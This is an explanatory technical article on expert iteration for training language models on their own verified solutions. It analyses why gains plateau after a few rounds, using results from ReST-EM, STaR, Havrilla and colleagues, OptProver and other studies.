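# Plateaus, overfitting and error accumulation across rounds of expert iteration on language models

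## How expert iteration works, and what counts as a plateau, overfitting or error accumulation

Expert iteration trains a language model on its own solutions. The model attempts each problem in a training set many times, and an automatic check discards the attempts with wrong answers. Fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) on the remaining attempts produces a new model. This cycle, called a round, then repeats with the new model on the same problems. Researchers use the method mostly for mathematics and programming, where checking answers by computer costs very little but paying people to write worked solutions is expensive.

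The name "expert iteration" predates its use with language models. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes the original 2017 method, which used tree search, a systematic look-ahead through possible moves, as the "expert" to improve on what a model would do unaided, and then trained the model to imitate the search. With language models, the expert is usually much cruder. It is the same model, sampled many times, with the failures deleted. Singh and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind, call their version ReST-EM. They found that improvement shrank after a couple of rounds, and that on programming problems a second round made the model worse.

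### One round on one problem

Suppose a teacher has 3 boxes of 4 pencils and gives away 2 pencils. How many remain? The answer key, a list of known correct final answers, gives 10. A round goes as follows.

1. The model writes K solutions, with some randomness so that they differ. Say K is 32, and 20 of the solutions end in 10 while the other 12 end in 14 or 24.
2. A program compares each final number with the key and discards the 12 that do not match. Nobody reads the reasoning. One of the 20 survivors runs "two boxes hold 8 pencils, and 2 more make 10", which is wrong about the boxes and wrong about the 2, and it passes.
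3. A cap limits how many solutions to one problem may stay. With a cap of 10, half of the 20 go.
4. The remaining 10, together with the accepted solutions to all the other problems, become the fine-tuning data.
5. The fine-tuned model starts the next round at step 1.

For MATH, a collection of competition problems with 7,500 in its training set, Singh and colleagues drew 32 samples per problem and kept at most 10 correct solutions to each. For APPS, a set of programming exercises, they drew 64 samples per problem and checked them with test cases instead of an answer key. The cap keeps easy problems, which yield many more correct solutions than hard ones, from filling the training data.

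In this example, the model's solve rate, the probability that one sample is correct, is about 20/32, or 63%. The bad solution about two boxes is a flawed accepted solution, which many papers call a false positive.

### The objective behind the loop

Write $x$ for a problem, $y$ for a solution and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes $y$ when given $x$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is 1 if the solution passes the check and 0 if it fails. In round $i$, ReST-EM collects a dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$ of samples and then trains the model to maximise

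$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_i}\left[\, r(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\right].$$

With a reward of 0 or 1, rejected samples contribute nothing, so training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the accepted samples. Training within a round continues as long as the score on a separate validation set improves.

The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure for fitting models that have an unobserved part. Singh and colleagues treat "this solution is good" as an event $O=1$ whose probability is proportional to the reward, and set out to make that event likely. Doing so directly would mean summing over every text the model could write. They therefore maximise a lower bound:

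$$\log p(O=1 \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(y \mid x)}\left[\log p(O=1 \mid x,y)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[\,q(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\right].$$

Here $q$ is an auxiliary distribution over solutions, and the KL term measures how far it is from the model's own distribution. The E-step holds the model fixed and chooses the $q$ that maximizes the bound, which is $q(y \mid x) \propto r(x,y)\,p_{\theta}(y \mid x)$. This is the model's own distribution restricted to solutions that pass the check, so sampling from the model and discarding the failures draws from it. The M-step holds $q$ fixed and fine-tunes the model towards it. Neither step can lower the bound, so in theory the loop never makes the model worse.

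That guarantee covers only the training problems, and it assumes that each step reaches its optimum, whereas a real round uses a few dozen samples per problem and stops training early. If the M-step matched $q$ perfectly, the model would, after one round, solve every training problem on which its solve rate had been above zero, and a second round would change nothing. Later rounds therefore help or hurt only because, in practice, the fit is partial, the samples are few, and training on one problem changes the model's behaviour on others.

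In the ideal loop, the E-step scales up all accepted solutions to a problem by the same factor, so the share with bad reasoning does not change. If 1 in 20 accepted solutions was flawed before the update, 1 in 20 is flawed after it. If the flawed share grows in a real loop, the growth must come from something else, such as harder problems entering the data or a bad habit spreading between problems.

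### Where the variants differ

ReST-EM belongs to a family of methods that share an outline but differ in most of the details, including how they sample solutions. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, so each problem gets one solution per round. The alternative is random sampling at some temperature, a setting that controls how often unlikely tokens appear. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 and got worse models, because more of the right answers came with wrong reasoning. Singh and colleagues still sampled at 0.7, and Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, used 1.0 to get more varied solutions. A stronger model may well tolerate more randomness than the one used in STaR, GPT-J,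 a small model of 6 billion parameters that could barely do the tasks at the start.

The number of distinct correct solutions grows more slowly than the number of samples. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) ran one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the simplest form of expert iteration. They sampled 100 solutions per problem, discarded those with wrong answers or wrong arithmetic, and kept one for each distinct list of equations. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced an average of 53.3 correct solutions per problem, but only 5.25 distinct ones.

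A second choice is whether each round's fine-tuning restarts from the original base model or continues from the previous round's model. ReST, the method that ReST-EM simplifies, continues, while STaR and ReST-EM restart to limit overfitting. Later experiments have given conflicting results on which is better.

Methods also differ in the data they train on. ReST-EM trains only on the current round's samples. Havrilla and colleagues merge each round's new samples with all earlier ones, and both ReST and rejection-sampling fine-tuning add human-written solutions. Some authors use "accumulating" to mean continuing from the previous model, which is different from keeping old data.

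STaR also uses rationalization on problems the model fails. It shows the model the correct answer as a hint, asks for reasoning that leads to it, and stores that reasoning without the hint, as though the model had found it unaided. This adds hard problems to the training data. ReST-EM omits rationalization because, in preliminary experiments, it led to many more flawed solutions being accepted.

| Method | Samples per problem and round | Fine-tuning starts from | Training data | Shows the answer as a hint | Rounds |
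|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, greedy | Base model | Current round | Yes, for failed problems | Until the score plateaus |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (Yuan and colleagues) | 100, temperature 0.7 | Base model | Human solutions plus distinct accepted samples | No | 1 |
| ReST | Several, random | Previous round's model | Human solutions plus samples | No | Several |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64, temperature 0.7 | Base model | Current round, at most 10 per problem | No | Several |
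| Havrilla and colleagues | 96, temperature 1.0 | Base model | All rounds so far | No | Until the validation score saturates |

### A round is not a fixed unit

These choices make it hard to compare "after three rounds" across studies. Rounds can also differ greatly in length within a single run. Zelikman and colleagues normally trained for 40 steps in the first round of STaR and increased the number by 20% each round. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) use the same schedule in *AdaSTaR* but count it in examples, with 320 in the first round (8 per step), 384 in the second, and so on. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Zelikman and colleagues had to cap the schedule at the thirtieth round, which had 7,912 steps, almost 200 times as many as the first. Their addition experiments with rationalization instead started with 300 steps and added 20 per round.

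Koh and colleagues also ran several variants on the same model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and recorded how much computation each had used when it reached its best test score. On a set of school science questions, STaR peaked at round 13 and ReST-EM at round 4. ReST-EM still used more computation to reach its peak, 637 petaFLOPs against 351 (one petaFLOP is $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations), because each of its rounds used about six times as much as one of STaR's.

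The number of rounds before a plateau also depends on the starting model and the number of samples. In the GSM8K experiments of Havrilla and colleagues, loops that drew their first samples from a model already fine-tuned on human solutions levelled off after two rounds, while those that began with the plain pretrained model took four or five. Cutting the samples per problem from 96 to 4 increased the number of rounds but greatly reduced the total number of samples, and final accuracy was a few percentage points lower. A reported plateau after two rounds is therefore hard to interpret without the sampling budget and training schedule.

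### Its place beside online reinforcement learning

Expert iteration freezes the model while collecting a large batch of samples, and only then trains it. Online reinforcement learning, which now gets most of the attention in training models to reason, updates the model continually and always samples from the newest version. The practical difference can be small. Havrilla and colleagues compared expert iteration with PPO, a widely used online algorithm, and found similar results, with expert iteration ahead in most settings.

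By 2025 expert iteration was typically one stage in a longer training pipeline. Koh and colleagues point to two reasoning models, Kimi k1.5, which used a STaR-type procedure to enlarge its supervised fine-tuning data, and DeepSeek-R1, where such a stage helped with reasoning that was hard to follow, mixed several languages or ran too long. Much of the remaining training in both models is online reinforcement learning. Other systems combine the two methods more closely. The one in *ReST-RL* (2025) filters samples by reward, as expert iteration does, but keeps only the beginnings of selected solutions. The model then writes new endings and learns from them through online reinforcement learning, whereas expert iteration would train it to imitate the original endings.

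### What the scores measure

The most common score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, though many papers report greedy accuracy instead. Pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. For a problem with solve rate $s$ and independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-s)^k$, and pass@k is the average of this chance over all problems.

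Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at ten attempts the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. Havrilla and colleagues found a smaller divergence in practice. When they doubled the length of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on human solutions, greedy accuracy rose from 36% to 41% but pass@96 fell from 76% to 72%.

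The meaning of a score also depends on which problems it covers. A training score covers the problems used in the loop. A held-out test uses other problems from the same source, such as the official test portions of MATH and APPS. A transfer test uses problems from a different source or task. Singh and colleagues used GSM8K and a Hungarian school-leaving exam to test transfer in models trained on MATH, and HumanEval, another programming benchmark, for models trained on APPS.

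### Three phenomena, and one falling curve

A *plateau* occurs when the held-out score stops rising from round to round, whatever the cause. The training score may still be rising, or it may have flattened too, which suggests that the model has run out of unsolved problems that it can solve.

*Overfitting* means that the training score rises while the held-out score stalls or falls, so identifying it requires both scores. If the held-out score stays flat while the training score rises, that counts as both a plateau and overfitting.

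*Error accumulation* is a rise in training-data errors over several rounds. In a loop with an answer key, the accepted final answers are right if the key is, but the reasoning or code behind them can still be wrong. The fraction of accepted samples with such errors is the flawed share, and accumulation means that it grows. In self-labelled training, where the model's own majority answer often replaces the key, the labels themselves can be wrong, and label accuracy may decline. A high error level in one round does not establish accumulation in either case. For instance, Koh and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, look for flawed reasoning in 100 accepted samples per method, all from a single matched round. This is good evidence of how the two methods compare, but it can't show whether the flawed share was growing.

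Suppose a held-out score drops from 30% after the first round to 28% after the second. Overfitting would explain the drop, but so would error accumulation, if the model learned errors from flawed solutions in the second round's data. The training score can't distinguish the two explanations, because it can rise in both cases. The check counts a flawed solution as a success if its final answer is right. Telling the explanations apart requires reading the accepted solutions from both rounds or applying a stricter check to them.

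A model that has stopped improving could also easily show such a dip, because the standard error of a 30% score on a test of 500 problems is about 2 percentage points. Fine-tuning adds further noise. Singh and colleagues got a slightly lower score with 4,000 training questions than with 2,000. They suggested that variance between runs might be the cause, but lacked the resources to repeat the runs and measure it.

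Published results sometimes leave out the drop. Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR until the score saturated and reported the best result, while Koh and colleagues drew each learning curve only up to its best round. Both are reasonable ways to compare methods at their strongest, but ending a curve at its best round hides any later decline.

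## The ReST-EM experiments, round by round

Singh and colleagues published their ReST-EM results for the rounds after the peak. They plotted the scores on the training and test problems together, and the two scores diverge early.

### Models, problems and tests

The experiments used three models from PaLM 2, a family of language models from Google in 2023: PaLM 2-S, the larger PaLM 2-L, and Codey, a version of PaLM 2-S for programming. For mathematics, the training set was the 7,500 MATH problems. For programming, Singh and colleagues used 2,342 training problems, all from the introductory tier of APPS. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) describes this tier as problems that most programmers with one or two years of experience can answer without complicated algorithms, such as counting the vowels in a string.

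A MATH round produced 240,000 attempts, at 32 samples per problem, and an APPS round produced about 150,000, at 64 per problem. Each problem could contribute at most ten accepted solutions, which limited a round to 75,000 mathematics solutions or 23,420 programs. The real numbers were lower because the models never solved some problems. In one comparison, Singh and colleagues counted about 5,000 MATH questions with at least one correct sample, so roughly a third of the training set contributed nothing.

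Each fine-tuning example contained a few worked examples, the question and an accepted solution, and the model learned to predict only the solution. Singh and colleagues tested each round's model with greedy decoding on the same dataset's test set and on the matching transfer test, GSM8K or HumanEval. Round zero is the pretrained model. They also fine-tuned the same models on human-written solutions as another baseline.

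### The learning curves

On both datasets the training score rose roughly in a straight line, by about the same amount each round. The test score did not.

On MATH, most of the improvement in the test score came in the first round, and later gains were small. Singh and colleagues report that PaLM 2-L scored 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third, with an overall improvement of 6.34 percentage points. If they measured that improvement from the original model to the third round, the starting score was about 35.6%. The additional rounds of training on MATH also improved scores on GSM8K, a separate dataset.

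On APPS, nearly all the gain came in the first round. The second round lowered the APPS test score, and HumanEval scores fell as well. Singh and colleagues show the size of the decline only in plotted curves. They report APPS improvements of 5.6 points for Codey and 6.4 for PaLM 2-L.

A fall like this is stronger evidence when the test is larger. The introductory tier has 1,000 test problems, so a score between 20% and 40% has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.5 points from the choice of problems alone. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and near 50% its standard error is almost 4 points. A fall on both tests is better evidence than a fall on either alone, but both scores come from the same trained models, so an unlucky fine-tuning run could lower both at once.

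The larger model gained slightly more than the smaller one on both datasets. On MATH, it gained 6.34 points and PaLM 2-S gained 5.94, though the caption of the plotted curves names Codey as the smaller model. Yuan and colleagues had found the opposite on GSM8K, where model-generated data helped larger models less. A gap of 0.4 points between single runs is too small to settle the disagreement, but Singh and colleagues are right that further gains are usually harder for a model with a higher starting score.

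### Three rounds against one large round

The third round also added a third batch of samples, so the extra gain on MATH may have come simply from drawing more solutions. If so, one large batch from the original model would have worked as well, without repeating the loop.

Singh and colleagues tested whether sampling more solutions in a single round could replace further rounds, using PaLM 2-L on MATH. They sampled three times the usual number of solutions per problem from the base model and fine-tuned once on the resulting data. The fine-tuned model scored 40.3%, below the 41% of the ordinary second round and the 41.9% of the third.

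Each ReST-EM round starts afresh with only its own samples, so the third-round model learned from about a third as much data as the control model. It still scored 1.6 points higher. Its training solutions came from a better sampler, a model that two earlier rounds had already improved. Such a model can solve some problems that the original almost never solved, and it may also write cleaner solutions to the problems that both can solve. The control doesn't separate these two effects.

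The differences are small enough to need checking against noise. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced a collection of 12,500 problems, which leaves 5,000 for testing. The 0.7-point lead of the second round over the control therefore comes to 35 problems, and the 1.6-point lead of the third to 80. When two models take the same test, the noise in the difference depends on how often exactly one of them solves a problem. If that happens on a fraction $d$ of $n$ problems, the standard error of the difference is about

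$$\sqrt{d/n}.$$

If the two models disagree on one problem in five, the standard error with $n = 5{,}000$ is about 0.6 points. The second round's lead is barely larger than that and could easily be chance. The third round's lead is about two and a half times as large, so chance in the choice of test problems is an unlikely explanation. This calculation leaves out variation between fine-tuning runs, which nobody measured here.

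So the control gives moderate evidence that later rounds on MATH add something that more samples from the original model would not, though they add little. Based on the estimated starting score of 35.6%, the single large round produced about 4.7 of the 6.3 points gained, or three-quarters. There was no matching experiment on APPS, where the case for stopping after one round is much stronger.

### Whose solutions the model learns from

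Part of ReST-EM's advantage over training on human solutions comes from having more data, since MATH has one human solution per problem and ReST-EM can generate ten. To control for this, Singh and colleagues took the roughly 5,000 questions that the model had solved at least once. They fine-tuned one copy of PaLM 2-L on the human solution to each question and another on one randomly chosen solution by the model. The second copy scored higher. Full ReST-EM, with several solutions per question and three rounds, did better again, but it increased both the number of solutions and the number of rounds, so this comparison can't show how much the extra rounds contributed.

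Singh and colleagues suggest that model-written solutions work better than human ones because they are closer to what the model would write itself. But solutions from a different model also worked well. PaLM 2-S did better when fine-tuned on PaLM 2-L's solutions, one per question, than on human solutions, even though the human data covered more questions. With several solutions per question from PaLM 2-L's final round, PaLM 2-S also did better than it had by running ReST-EM on its own samples.

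Better data improved PaLM 2-S further, so its plateau on MATH came before the limit of what a model of its size could learn from these problems. According to Singh and colleagues, the data likely helped because PaLM 2-L had solved more of the training questions, and PaLM 2-S could not learn from questions that its own loop had not solved.

### Effects beyond the main score

Fine-tuning can raise a model's greedy accuracy while making its sampled solutions less varied. Singh and colleagues checked PaLM 2-L for this by sampling many solutions per problem at a temperature of 1.0 and comparing pass@k before and after ReST-EM. The fine-tuned model scored higher at every k they plotted, and the gap was usually widest at k = 1.

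The ReST-EM experiments also included majority voting, in which the model answers a question many times and its most common answer counts. With 64 samples per MATH question, the fine-tuned PaLM 2-L scored 48.82% and the original 44.02%. This gain of 4.8 points is smaller than the gain in single-attempt accuracy. The original model with 64 votes also scored higher than the fine-tuned model did in one attempt after three rounds (41.9%). Much of ReST-EM's effect was to make the model produce on its first try an answer that it could already produce often.

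A breakdown by difficulty supports the same conclusion. Singh and colleagues sorted MATH questions into four groups by how often the original model solved them, again at a temperature of 1.0. All four groups improved. Questions the original model had solved between 25% and 75% of the time improved most, even though those it had solved less than 25% of the time had the most room to improve.

Singh and colleagues looked for damage outside mathematics and programming using Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks on which earlier language models had scored below the average human rater. They found no major decline on any task. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the model trained on MATH did better than the original, as did the one trained on APPS, though only slightly. All three models scored about the same when the prompt asked for the answer directly. The researchers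 show a spread only for these results, and it is across several checkpoints (saved states of a model), so it may differ from the spread across separate training runs.

The last transfer test was the 2023 Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics, which was graded by hand using the examiners' marking scheme. After ReST-EM training on MATH, PaLM 2-L scored above every other model in the comparison except GPT-4. Several models specialised for mathematics had done well on GSM8K but badly on this exam, so the result is some evidence that the training taught PaLM 2-L more than the style of a familiar benchmark.

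These checks all compare the original model with a fine-tuned one. They are good evidence that ReST-EM as a whole did little visible harm to PaLM 2-L, but they don't track pass@k or Big-Bench Hard scores from round to round. If a model gained a lot of variety in the first round and lost some of it in the third, a comparison with the original would still show a gain.

### Restarting and the fall on APPS

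Singh and colleagues compared restarting with continuing on APPS, using Codey. The APPS scores were similar. On HumanEval, restarting was substantially better.

The HumanEval result supports restarting, at least for this model and dataset. Continuing seems to have fitted the model more closely to the APPS exercises and made it worse at other programming problems. The APPS result is more useful for explaining the decline. If the second round did harm because training had accumulated in the same weights, restarting should have prevented it, but it did not. A restarted model inherits only the solutions it trains on from earlier rounds. Stopping each round by its validation score should also catch simple overtraining. So unless the decline was chance, the most likely cause is the second round's data.

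Repetition is one possible cause. By the second round, the model that writes the samples has already trained on up to ten accepted programs for each exercise, so the 64 new samples it writes for that exercise may be close copies of those programs. The copies would pass the tests and raise the training score, but the base model would then learn from a narrower set of programs than it did in the first round. Counting the distinct accepted programs in each round would show whether this happened.

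### Was the problem set too small?

Singh and colleagues suspect that the fall on APPS comes from "overfitting on the small set of training problems", and that overfitting is worse on APPS than on MATH because APPS is about a third of the size.

The pattern is overfitting, but its cause is uncertain. Dataset size is a reasonable guess, because fewer problems give the model fewer chances to learn something general and more chances to learn the peculiarities of each one. The curves are consistent with this, separating mildly on the larger dataset and more on the smaller one. But the two datasets also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

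| | MATH | APPS, introductory tier |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 7,500 | 2,342 |
| Test problems | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Samples per problem and round | 32 | 64 |
| Most solutions kept per round | 75,000 | 23,420 |
| What the model writes | Reasoning and a final answer | A Python program |
| Correctness check | Match with the known answer | Test cases |
| Model in the plot of training against test scores | PaLM 2-L | Codey |

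As the last row shows, the plot comparing training and test scores uses PaLM 2-L for mathematics and Codey for programming, so the model changes along with the dataset. A smaller model might overfit more or less than a larger one on the same problems.

MATH and APPS also check answers differently. MATH answers have a single standard form, so a program can score them by exact match, as *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* explains. An APPS solution passes if it gives the right output on a list of test inputs, and those lists are much shorter for training problems than for test problems. Hendrycks and colleagues count 131,777 test cases for all 10,000 problems, with an average of 21.2 for each of the 5,000 test problems, which leaves about five for each training problem. The APPS training score therefore comes from a less strict check than the test score, and weak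 tests that let faulty programs into the second round's data could instead explain the fall.

The dataset-size ablation can't show whether a small training set makes the second round harmful, as the explanation requires, because Singh and colleagues ran only one round at each size. They ran ReST-EM with PaLM 2-L on subsets of MATH and found that 1,000 questions were enough for a significant gain, and that larger sets generally gave more. This fits the first round on APPS, where 2,342 problems also produced a solid gain.

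In the same ablation, performance dropped slightly between 2,000 and 4,000 questions, which Singh and colleagues say may be due to variance between runs. That is a fair reading, since doubling the data is unlikely to have hurt, but the same variance can also make a second round look harmful. The evidence for a decline on APPS is stronger, because the fall appeared on two tests while the training score kept rising, but without repeated runs no one can say how often it would recur. Later work has found similar declines elsewhere, including a small dip in the third round of a rerun on GSM8K in *RSI*, an unreviewed code repository from 2026, though that also came from a single training run.

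A direct test would be to cut MATH to 2,342 problems, keep the model, the check and the number of samples the same, and repeat the three-round run several times. If test scores then fell after the first round, the smaller number of problems would be enough to cause the decline. If they kept rising slowly, as they did with all 7,500 problems, something else about APPS would have to explain the decline, such as its test cases or the narrowness of the programs that pass them.

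## Why the supply of newly solved problems runs out

In the ideal version of expert iteration, a second round would bring no further improvement. In practice, the model keeps improving for a few rounds, partly because each round of training fits the data imperfectly and partly because problems the model could not solve at first enter the data later. Both sources of improvement shrink quickly.

### Why the first round gains most

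Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, describe a training update general enough to cover several methods. A weight $w(x,y) \ge 0$ rescales the probability of each solution $y$ to a problem $x$, and training moves the model of round $t$ towards the result:

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; w(x,y)\, p_t(y \mid x).$$

In a loop with an answer key, the weight is the reward $r$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Repeating the update multiplies the weights, but $r \times r = r$, so two perfect rounds have the same effect as one.

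A graded weight would spread the gain over several rounds. *Mind the Gap*, by Song and colleagues, includes as an example a version of reinforcement learning that penalizes moving away from the previous model. The weight is $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and each round multiplies the odds of a correct solution by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a solve rate of 10% rises to 23%, then 45%, then 69%, so the second and third rounds gain more than the first. Expert iteration can get much of its gain in round one because its filter discards every failure immediately instead of making failures somewhat less likely.

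A round of training that doesn't fully fit its data leaves room for later rounds to improve on the same problems. If each round closes half the distance to a perfect score on those problems, a model that starts at 40% reaches 70%, then 85%, then 92.5%, with each gain half as large as the last. This example applies to loops that continue training the previous round's model. ReST-EM restarts from the base model each round, so a partial fit in one round helps the next only through the solutions the improved model writes for the new training data.

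The other source of later gains is problems the model had not solved in earlier rounds. Training on solved problems can raise the solve rate on unsolved ones, but an unsolved problem enters the training data only when the model samples a correct solution.

### The chance that a problem enters the data

If a model solves a problem at rate $s$ and draws $K$ samples, the chance that the problem enters the data is $1-(1-s)^K$, the same formula that underlies pass@k. With 32 samples, as in the ReST-EM runs on MATH, the chance is about 97% at a solve rate of 0.1, 28% at 0.01 and 3% at 0.001. The table gives the chances for other sample sizes that researchers have used.

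| Solve rate | 4 samples | 8 samples | 32 samples | 96 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 28% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3% | 9% |

Drawing more samples adds few newly solved problems among those the model solves fairly often or almost never. With 32 samples per problem, nearly all problems with a 10% solve rate already enter the data, so tripling the number of samples adds few more. A problem with a 0.1% solve rate would need almost 700 samples for an even chance of at least one correct solution.

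Suppose a training set has 1,000 problems, of which 600 have a solve rate of 10%, 200 have 1% and 200 have 0.1%. If the solve rates never changed, the first round of 32 samples per problem would add about 641 problems to the data, the second 66 and the third 36. The supply falls by nine-tenths after one round, even though more than 350 problems are still unsolved, because most of the easy ones have already been solved.

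In this example the later rounds draw more samples from an unchanged model, whereas a real second round samples from a better one. If training on other problems raises a problem's solve rate from 0.1% to 1%, its chance of entering the data in the next round rises from 3% to 28%. The original model would need about 320 samples to match that. This may partly explain why the third round of ReST-EM on MATH beat a single round with three times as many samples. The supply runs out when neither more samples nor transfer from other problems lets the model solve many of the remaining problems.

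### Llama-2 on grade-school problems

Havrilla and colleagues ran expert iteration on GSM8K with two sizes of Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, and drew 96 samples per problem. The runs levelled off after two rounds when they started from a fine-tuned model and after four or five when they started from a pretrained one. For the first batch of samples, the pretrained models had two worked examples in their prompts.

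| Start | Model size | Greedy accuracy before | Greedy accuracy after | Pass@96 before | Pass@96 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 7 billion | 41% | 48% | 72% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned | 13 billion | 48% | 53% | 84% | 88% |
| Pretrained | 7 billion | 5% | 31% | 22% | 45% |
| Pretrained | 13 billion | 3% | 40% | 27% | 83% |

The pass@96 scores may explain why the two starts needed different numbers of rounds. When a loop draws 96 samples per problem, pass@96 on the training problems is the share of problems that enter the data. The scores in the table are only a rough guide to this share because they come from test problems and a lower sampling temperature. In the first round, they were about 72% for the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model and about 22% for the pretrained one. This suggests that the fine-tuned model's loop collects most of its problems in the first round, while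 the pretrained model's loop collects them more gradually.

Havrilla and colleagues conclude that training barely explores beyond what fine-tuned models can already produce. Their main evidence comes from a 7-billion-parameter model that, after light fine-tuning, solved 76% of problems within 96 attempts (pass@96). Further fine-tuning lowered this to the 72% in the table. Expert iteration reached 80%, 4 points above the lightly fine-tuned model, while it raised greedy accuracy by 12 points. It mostly taught the model to solve on the first attempt problems it could already solve within 96.

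Two other results from the same experiments fit this conclusion. PPO, the online algorithm, reached similar pass@96 scores even though it trains very differently. Adding a learned judge to the correctness check did not change the greedy accuracy of expert iteration from the fine-tuned start at either model size, as one would expect if the problem was a shortage of new correct solutions rather than a failure to recognise them.

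Havrilla and colleagues also tried to help PPO reach harder problems. In one experiment, the model had to finish a nearly complete human solution, and the researchers removed more of the solution in later attempts. In another, they prioritised training on problems from which the model seemed to have most to learn. Neither method did better than ordinary PPO. They suspect limited exploration is the reason, and think such methods might help more on a harder dataset with longer solutions.

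Havrilla and colleagues measured the variety of solutions in two ways, by differences in their text and by differences in their sequences of calculations. Both measures rose during the first two rounds, when accuracy also rose most. The variety of calculations then stopped growing and in some cases fell slightly. By the fourth round, almost every solution from the larger model had unique wording, but its variety of calculations had peaked two rounds earlier. Solutions that differ only in wording add samples to the training data but no new ways to solve problems.

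The results from training that started with the pretrained models complicate the claim about exploration. Pass@96 doubled for the smaller model and tripled for the larger one, so the trained models solved many problems that the originals had missed in 96 attempts. Some of this gain probably came from drawing out ability the models already had. The larger pretrained model scored lower than the smaller one on its first attempt (3% against 5%), which suggests that the two-example prompt brought out much less than either model could do. Even after training, neither model had a higher pass@96 than the fine-tuned model of its size. The evidence therefore supports a limit close to what light fine-tuning can reach, not at what the pretrained model produces when prompted.

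### A theorem prover on unfamiliar mathematics

GSM8K is a narrow and fairly easy dataset, so a model that trains on a harder subject might run out of newly solved problems more slowly. *OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) used expert iteration to move a theorem prover from olympiad problems to undergraduate optimization, the mathematics of finding minima and maxima. The model proposes one proof step at a time, and a search program explores the most promising branches. The proofs are written in Lean, a programming language whose software rejects any proof with an invalid step, which is a far stricter check than matching a final answer.

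Scores on OptBench, a set of 400 optimization problems, followed the familiar pattern, rising sharply in the first round and by smaller amounts in each later round. The original prover solved 13.25% of the problems with the smallest search budget and 32% with a budget 32 times as large. After two rounds, the scores were 28.75% and 50%, gains of 62 and 72 problems.

The training data also included proofs from two textbooks, which the researchers had translated into Lean, so some of that gain may have come from those proofs. But Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the textbook proofs alone made the prover worse, because their style differed from the one it had learned. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the model's own proofs.

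Li and colleagues suggest that the first round deals with easy and moderate problems, and that later rounds face long proofs which leave little room for mistakes. In a simplified model where each step succeeds with probability 0.9 and one bad step ruins the proof, a 10-step proof succeeds 35% of the time and a 50-step proof about 0.5%. With 32 attempts, the short proof is almost certain to enter the training data, while the long one has a 15% chance. If training then raises the reliability of each step to 0.95, the 50-step proof succeeds nearly 8% of the time and its chance of entering the data rises to 92%. The actual search can recover from bad steps, so its odds are better, but modest improvements in basic skill can still make more problems solvable in the same way.

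The increase from 32% to 50% on the larger budget is also much bigger than the increase in pass@96 that Havrilla and colleagues found from their fine-tuned start. The difference may come from how much the model had already trained on the subject. The original prover was trained mainly on olympiad mathematics, which uses few of the definitions in OptBench. On MiniF2F, an olympiad benchmark, the finished OptProver improved slightly on the small budget and not at all on the large one. On ProofNet, a general undergraduate benchmark, the number of problems solved rose from 21 to 31 on the small budget and from 42 to 49 on the large one. These scores are consistent with the idea that expert iteration finds more new solutions in subjects the model has trained on less, but they don't isolate the effect of the rounds, because the finished model had an extra stage of training after expert iteration.

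### How easy problems crowd the data

The hard problems that do enter the data contribute few solutions. With 32 samples per problem, a problem with a 50% solve rate produces about 16 correct solutions, while one with a 1% solve rate produces 0.32 on average, a ratio of 50 to 1. If training raises the easy problem's solve rate to 90% but not the hard one's, the ratio in the next round is 90 to 1. ReST-EM's cap of ten solutions per problem holds the ratio at about 31 to 1 in both rounds, which stops the imbalance from growing but does not remove it.

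Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, attribute the plateau to this imbalance. They use "tail narrowing" to mean the gradual loss of rare material, here solutions to hard problems. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, varying the number of samples per problem. With one or two samples, three of the four models fell below their first-round scores. With more samples, the models improved but stopped progressing after the third round.

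Ding and colleagues also report that the first round brought the largest gains, but that round used the human-written solutions that came with the dataset. The large early gain is therefore weak evidence of how much a model learns from its own solutions. The plateau is more informative, and it came after only two rounds of training on self-generated data.

To test the role of hard problems, they added one human-written solution for every problem on which all of the model's samples had failed. Scores were higher for every model and sample size they plotted, and the decline with one or two samples was smaller. This is good evidence that an answer-key loop does worse because it leaves out the problems it cannot solve. But the additions also brought in human writing that the ordinary loop lacked, so the difficulty of the problems may not explain the gain. Adding the same number of human solutions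 to problems the model had already solved would separate the two effects.

On MATH, Ding and colleagues found that the model's accepted solutions included a smaller share of problems from the hardest levels than the original human solutions did, and were shorter and more predictable. This shows an imbalance, but showing that it worsens with training would require the same measurement in every round.

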